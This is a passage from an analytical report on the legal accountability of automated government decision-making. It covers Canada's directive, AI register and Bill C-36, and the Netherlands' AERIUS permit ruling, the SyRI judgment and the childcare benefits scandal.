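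This resembles the French rulings that an officer's investigation makes the score irrelevant, and it has the same weakness, because software that selects or arranges what an officer sees can influence a refusal without leaving any trace in the reasons. But the applicant's argument was also very broad, since it would have made every refusal involving Chinook unreasonable until the government explained the tool. A claimant who could show that the display had left out a particular document would have a much stronger case and little need to mention AI. That evidence is hard to get, but an individual explanation of how the officer used the tool might supply it.

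### How far departments comply

On 28 November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) counts more than 400 systems across 42 institutions, some dating back to 1994. The difference between that figure and the number of published impact assessments is not a measure of non-compliance, because the two lists cover different things. The register includes early research projects and AI that plays no part in decisions about people. It is also limited to AI, whereas the directive covers some systems that apply rules written by officials.

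A system that is on the register but has no assessment may still be lawful. It may be in testing, predate April 2020, belong to an exempt body or have nothing to do with administrative decisions. A department is in breach only if none of these applies, it has no exception, and the system is already in use on real clients. To measure compliance, someone would have to check those facts for each entry.

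The register also contains less information than the government first described. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2025) promised information on how each model was trained, how well it performed and what the department had done about bias. The government's target for November 2025 was a minimum version using existing data, and it marked the commitment complete once that version was online. The Secretariat planned consultations in 2026 on improving the register.

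The best evidence of a compliance problem is in the monitoring part of the Secretariat's 2024 review, which had the stated goal to "increase and verify" compliance. The Secretariat would have had little reason to propose signed statements if departments were already confirming their compliance regularly. This suggests that it could not readily tell how many departments were in breach.

Some departments may also have struggled to understand what compliance required. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a House of Commons committee that people looked for the standard they had to meet and that it "wasn't developed" (openparliament.ca). The Secretariat now has guides on scope, peer review and the questionnaire. They help with procedure, but a department still has to judge whether an explanation is meaningful.

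### Directive or statute

The government argues that it needs a directive because the technology changes quickly and the rules must keep up. The record supports this, since the Treasury Board extended the directive to hiring systems in 2023 without a bill, while Parliament spent years on privacy reform and passed nothing. Two bills to replace the federal privacy law for businesses died, one in 2021 and the other in January 2025. The second also contained a general AI act.

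The same flexibility lets the government remove duties as easily as it adds them, as the proposal on source code showed. The executive also writes, applies and enforces the directive. A statute could give applicants a right they could enforce in court. It could also cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which the Treasury Board cannot bind by directive while the agency's founding act exempts it. A statute might still achieve little, since French claimants had one and courts found that a missing notice made no difference. Parliament would need to specify what happens to a decision when a department gives no notice or explanation.

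Other critics care more about oversight than legal form. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the AI safety organisation AIGS Canada asked for continuous monitoring and stronger human oversight. The Treasury Board could adopt both changes without legislation.

Bill C-36, introduced by the government on 15 June 2026, would create a statutory right to an explanation from businesses rather than the government. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, section 63 covers automated predictions, recommendations and decisions that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. On request, a business would have to explain the result, including the type and source of the personal information it used and the principal factors behind the result. The person could also make written representations to an employee able to review the decision. A regulator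 could impose penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and people could sue for damages once a breach was established.

If the bill passes, a bank's customer will have an enforceable right that a visa applicant lacks. The bill was still awaiting debate at second reading in the summer (Parliament of Canada, *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session*, 2026). *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 19 September that whether the bill would pass depended on the autumn session.

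Alberta has already legislated on automated decisions by its own public bodies. *Evolving AI Regulation in Canada* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) compares those provisions, in the province's Protection of Privacy Act, with Quebec's rules for businesses. In Quebec, people can learn which personal information a business used and the main factors behind a decision, but only if the decision was fully automated. A federal statute modelled on Quebec's rules would leave out most of the immigration decisions described above, because an officer makes every refusal. The directive already covers partially automated decisions, so a new statute would need to keep that scope and add a remedy.

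## The Netherlands: the SyRI judgment and the childcare benefits scandal

SyRI's opponents had no dedicated statute to invoke, so they relied on human rights law, which was enough to get the legislation struck down. General legal duties gave much less help to the tens of thousands of parents affected by the childcare benefits scandal, which involved a different system.

### Reasons for a calculated decision

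The General Administrative Law Act requires authorities to prepare their decisions carefully and give reasons for them. The leading case on authorities' obligations when software does part of the work is Raad van State (2017), a judgment about livestock farm permits by the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes between people and the government.

An environmental group challenged the permits because nitrogen from the farms settles on protected peatland. The authorities had to use AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen reaches each protected site. They also relied on a national programme that forecast a general fall in nitrogen. The court warned that opponents might see such partly automated decisions as a "black box" and be at a disadvantage in court because they could not check the basis for a permit. The responsible ministers therefore had to publish the choices,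 data and assumptions behind the programme in full, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that opponents, or an expert they hired, could dispute the figures and a judge could review them.

AERIUS was already free to use online and came with 190 fact sheets, but the government left gaps in its explanation of the inputs, which source code would have done little to fill. Measured ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000 although calculated emissions had, and the government did not explain in its documents how the forecast dealt with this. It also described its assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year as a safety margin without stating what growth it expected, so nobody could tell how large the margin was. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) lists ten such defects, including missing calculations behind the threshold below which a farm needed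 no permit.

The judgment can be read narrowly, because the court imposed the duty "in this case" and linked it to the precautionary principle in EU nature law. Benhadi argues for a wider reading, because the same court had reached similar results in 2015 and 2016 using only the general duty of care. In the 2015 case, about a ring road in Groningen, the minister had not attached the data behind a noise study and argued that the opponents' expert could have made an appointment to see them. The court held that the minister should have supplied the data without being asked. The wider reading gained support in August 2018, when the Supreme Court applied much the same reasoning to automated valuations of homes for property tax.

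A court may let a decision stand even if the authority broke this duty. The court did so in the 2016 case because the authority had handed over the data during the appeal. The duty also helps only people who have a decision to appeal. *Digitalisering*, a 2021 report by the Council of State's judicial division (Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak), explains that choosing and running an algorithm are factual acts, which nobody can challenge directly in the administrative courts. Those courts can annul a benefit decision that rests on a faulty algorithm, but they cannot order the agency to stop using it. They also cannot help someone whose own decision is correct but who objects that the algorithm discriminates against others.

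The invented family could therefore use the AERIUS reasoning to demand the figures behind its 2,000-euro debt, but it would have more trouble getting those behind its risk score. People who object to a selection system itself have to sue the state in the civil courts, as SyRI's opponents did in 2018.

### How SyRI selected people

SyRI grew out of earlier attempts to find fraud by linking files. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, officials compared the water consumption of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with the living situation they had declared. Legislation gave SyRI its own legal basis from 2014.

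Municipalities, the tax administration, two social insurance agencies, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could all take part. Two or more of them would agree on a project, usually covering a particular neighbourhood, and ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run it. They could supply up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, education, benefits, fines and civic integration. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes what happened next:

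1. The Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data for municipalities, combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. It ran the coded data through the risk model. Each indicator of possible fraud earned points, with more points for rarer indicators, and a total above a fixed cut-off produced a potential hit.
3. The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to the minister. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined them and decided which were worth investigating.
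4. The minister sent a risk report on each person selected to the participating bodies. Police and prosecutors could also ask for reports.

Suppose renting several garages earned 5 points, registering several cars in a short time earned 4, and the cut-off was 8. A benefit recipient would be a potential hit only if they did both. Garages and cars appear in the legislative history as examples of suspicious circumstances, but the actual indicators, points and cut-off were secret.

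A risk report meant only that someone deserved investigation. It did not always lead to one, and no authority could impose a penalty based on the report alone. The minister could keep the report in a register for up to two years.

The SyRI legislation did not require anyone to tell people that the system had processed their data or that a risk report named them, nor did it provide for individual explanations. The minister had to announce each project in the Government Gazette, which few residents were likely to read. Municipalities could send residents a model letter, and one project in Rotterdam did so, but the law did not require it. People who knew that the register existed could ask whether they were in it.

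### The judgment of 5 February 2020

The claimants were civil rights groups, an organisation representing psychotherapists and their patients, a national council of benefit clients and two writers. A trade union federation joined them. The court ruled the writers' claims inadmissible because they had shown no concrete link between their lives and the data in SyRI. Few people could have shown one, since the state did not tell them when it used their data. The client council could not proceed either, because it had no capacity to sue, but the other organisations could.

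The claimants mainly argued that SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of the aims listed in the article and is necessary in a democratic society. Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed about how seriously.

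The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning. The state replied that SyRI compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court could not tell who was right, because the state had disclosed neither the model nor its indicators. The court provisionally assumed that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed both. It also held that a risk report significantly affected the person it named, even if no investigation followed, but did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR.

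The court agreed with the state on the aim of the legislation. It accepted that social security depends on public support, that fraud undermines this support, and that the government should use new technology against fraud. The state put social security fraud at 153 million euros and fraud with other benefits at between 500 million and 1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute these figures. They argued that SyRI projects had caught hardly anyone, but the court answered that the state did not have to prove in advance that the instrument worked.

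The court ruled that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, because of its lack of transparency and the amount of data involved.

The state argued against disclosing the indicators because people would change their behaviour if they knew them. The court did not reject this concern outright, but found that without the indicators, people could not defend themselves against a risk report, and those whom SyRI had cleared could not check whether the state had been entitled to use their data. The state said that inspectors had validated the model, but the court could not verify this. It held that the legislation needed to provide insight into the model or "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight".

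A government could therefore probably keep some fraud indicators secret if an independent body examined them on the public's behalf. If SyRI really was a list of indicators with points, the state could have shown such a body the whole model in an afternoon. The court had difficulty because the state chose to withhold information, and it would have had the same difficulty however simple or complex the model was.

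Secrecy also mattered because SyRI might discriminate. The state confirmed that it had used the system only in so-called problem districts. The court did not consider this unlawful in itself, but it saw a risk that SyRI would make connections based on bias, for instance against poorer people or those with an immigration background. The court did not find that this had happened, but it found that nobody outside the government could check, and that the inspectorate's human review was not enough because its method was also secret.

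The court also considered the data protection principles of purpose limitation (using data only for specified purposes) and data minimisation (using no more data than those purposes require). The legislation stated its purposes clearly enough, but the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible" for SyRI. Each participating body judged only whether its own data were necessary. No independent party considered the combined effect before a project started, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

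The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, but left in place the general power to share data between agencies. It refused to order the state to disclose the models used in two projects, since the claimants could seek them through the administrative courts. It also refused to order the destruction of all the data.

The state announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. That ended SyRI, but no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. Parliament has since passed another data-sharing law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act of 2024, which lets public bodies pool personal data systematically, including for profiling. The Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak noted this similarity to SyRI when the law was still a bill.

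### The childcare benefits model

Parents received childcare benefit as a monthly advance, paid part of the childcare bill themselves and settled up after the end of the year. From 2013 the tax administration's benefits office used its own risk classification model, which learned from past applications marked as correct or incorrect. The model scored applications each month, and officials examined those with the highest scores.

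One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the office stopped using in October 2018. Non-Dutch parents living lawfully in the country could be entitled to the benefit, so the office had a reason to check residence status, but that did not justify treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials received no information about why a file had scored high, so they had to review applications without knowing what was supposed to be wrong with them. They could catch an obvious mistake by the model but could hardly notice that nationality had raised the score. SyRI's analysts at least saw the decoded data behind a hit.

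### What ruined the parents

A high score led to a check. The worst damage usually came afterwards, when the office demanded all the money back over a small error. Suppose a parent received 12,000 euros in a year and had to pay 1,500 euros of the childcare bill herself. If she could prove only 1,300 euros of those payments, the office could demand the full 12,000 euros back. It also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which usually barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

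The Council of State upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years, until it ruled on 23 October 2019 that the office could consider the circumstances and recover less. Its judges later acknowledged that they had kept to the strict approach for too long.

Many families came under suspicion without being selected by the model. In 2014 the office stopped payments to roughly 300 families because they used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that it suspected of fraud. In early 2021 the usual estimate was 26,000 affected parents. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied for redress, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. These totals include parents wronged by one or more of group investigations, demands for full repayment and selection by the model, so they do not measure the harm done by the model itself.

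In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 2.75 million euros for the benefits office's unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data. The office had used nationality in the model and in looking for organised fraud, and had kept records of the dual nationality of 1.4 million people that it no longer needed. The authority found that discrimination had taken place, whereas the SyRI court identified only a risk of it.

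In April 2022 the authority fined the tax administration another 3.7 million euros over a blacklist called the Fraud Signalling Facility. The list contained about 270,000 people. Many did not know they were on it, and some were there without good reason. The list was separate from the risk model, and people on it could face closer scrutiny or be refused debt relief.

### Where an explanation could have helped

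A letter at the selection stage saying that nationality had raised the score would have given a parent strong grounds for a discrimination complaint. Nobody sent one, and the officials could not have written it from the information on their screens.

During the check, a much simpler explanation might have helped parents more. Many sent in piles of documents without learning which one was missing. A sentence such as "we have no proof of your payment for March" would have let some of them fix the problem within a week. This has little to do with algorithms. The office already had to provide such an explanation under the old duty to give reasons, but it did not comply.

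An explanation helps someone contest a decision only if the law gives them a way to win. Before October 2019, even a perfect explanation would have achieved little once the office had demanded the money, because the courts accepted the rule. The parent in the example could have understood exactly why being 200 euros short meant she owed 12,000, and she would still have lost.

The people who exposed the affair did so without the help of any explanation law. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented families from the Eindhoven case and repeatedly found that the office had withheld documents. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of those families in 2017. From 2018, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published leaked and requested documents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. When some parents finally received their files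 in late 2019, officials had blacked out much of the text.

A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, blaming ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts for the scandal. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. In February 2024, a broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reached similarly harsh conclusions and warned that such a scandal could happen again.

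### The algorithm register

According to the Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak, the GDPR still contained the only enforceable statutory rules on algorithmic decisions in the Netherlands in 2021. The government preferred to start with guidelines and learn from experience. Amsterdam and Utrecht had set up public registers of their algorithms, and a national register followed in December 2022. Each entry describes an algorithm's purpose, the data it uses and, in general terms, how it works.

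It is hard to tell how complete the register is, partly because nobody has a reliable list of what it should contain. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, reported in 2021 that ministries used fully automated decisions only for simple administrative tasks with no impact on citizens. The Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak doubted this, pointing out that computers issue traffic fines and award child benefit with no human involvement. In 2022 the Court of Audit found that six of the nine government algorithms it examined failed to meet its basic requirements.

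In a survey dated October 2024, 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or trying out. Only 5% of these systems were in the public register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The missing 95% overstates the gap, because some of those systems were experiments or internal tools that citizens would not need to know about. But the survey covered only AI, and a register of algorithms should also include programs that apply written rules.

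Registration was voluntary when the register opened, although the government said it intended to make registration a legal duty. No such duty is confirmed as of December 2026. It would require government bodies to publish rules, but not to notify people or explain individual decisions.
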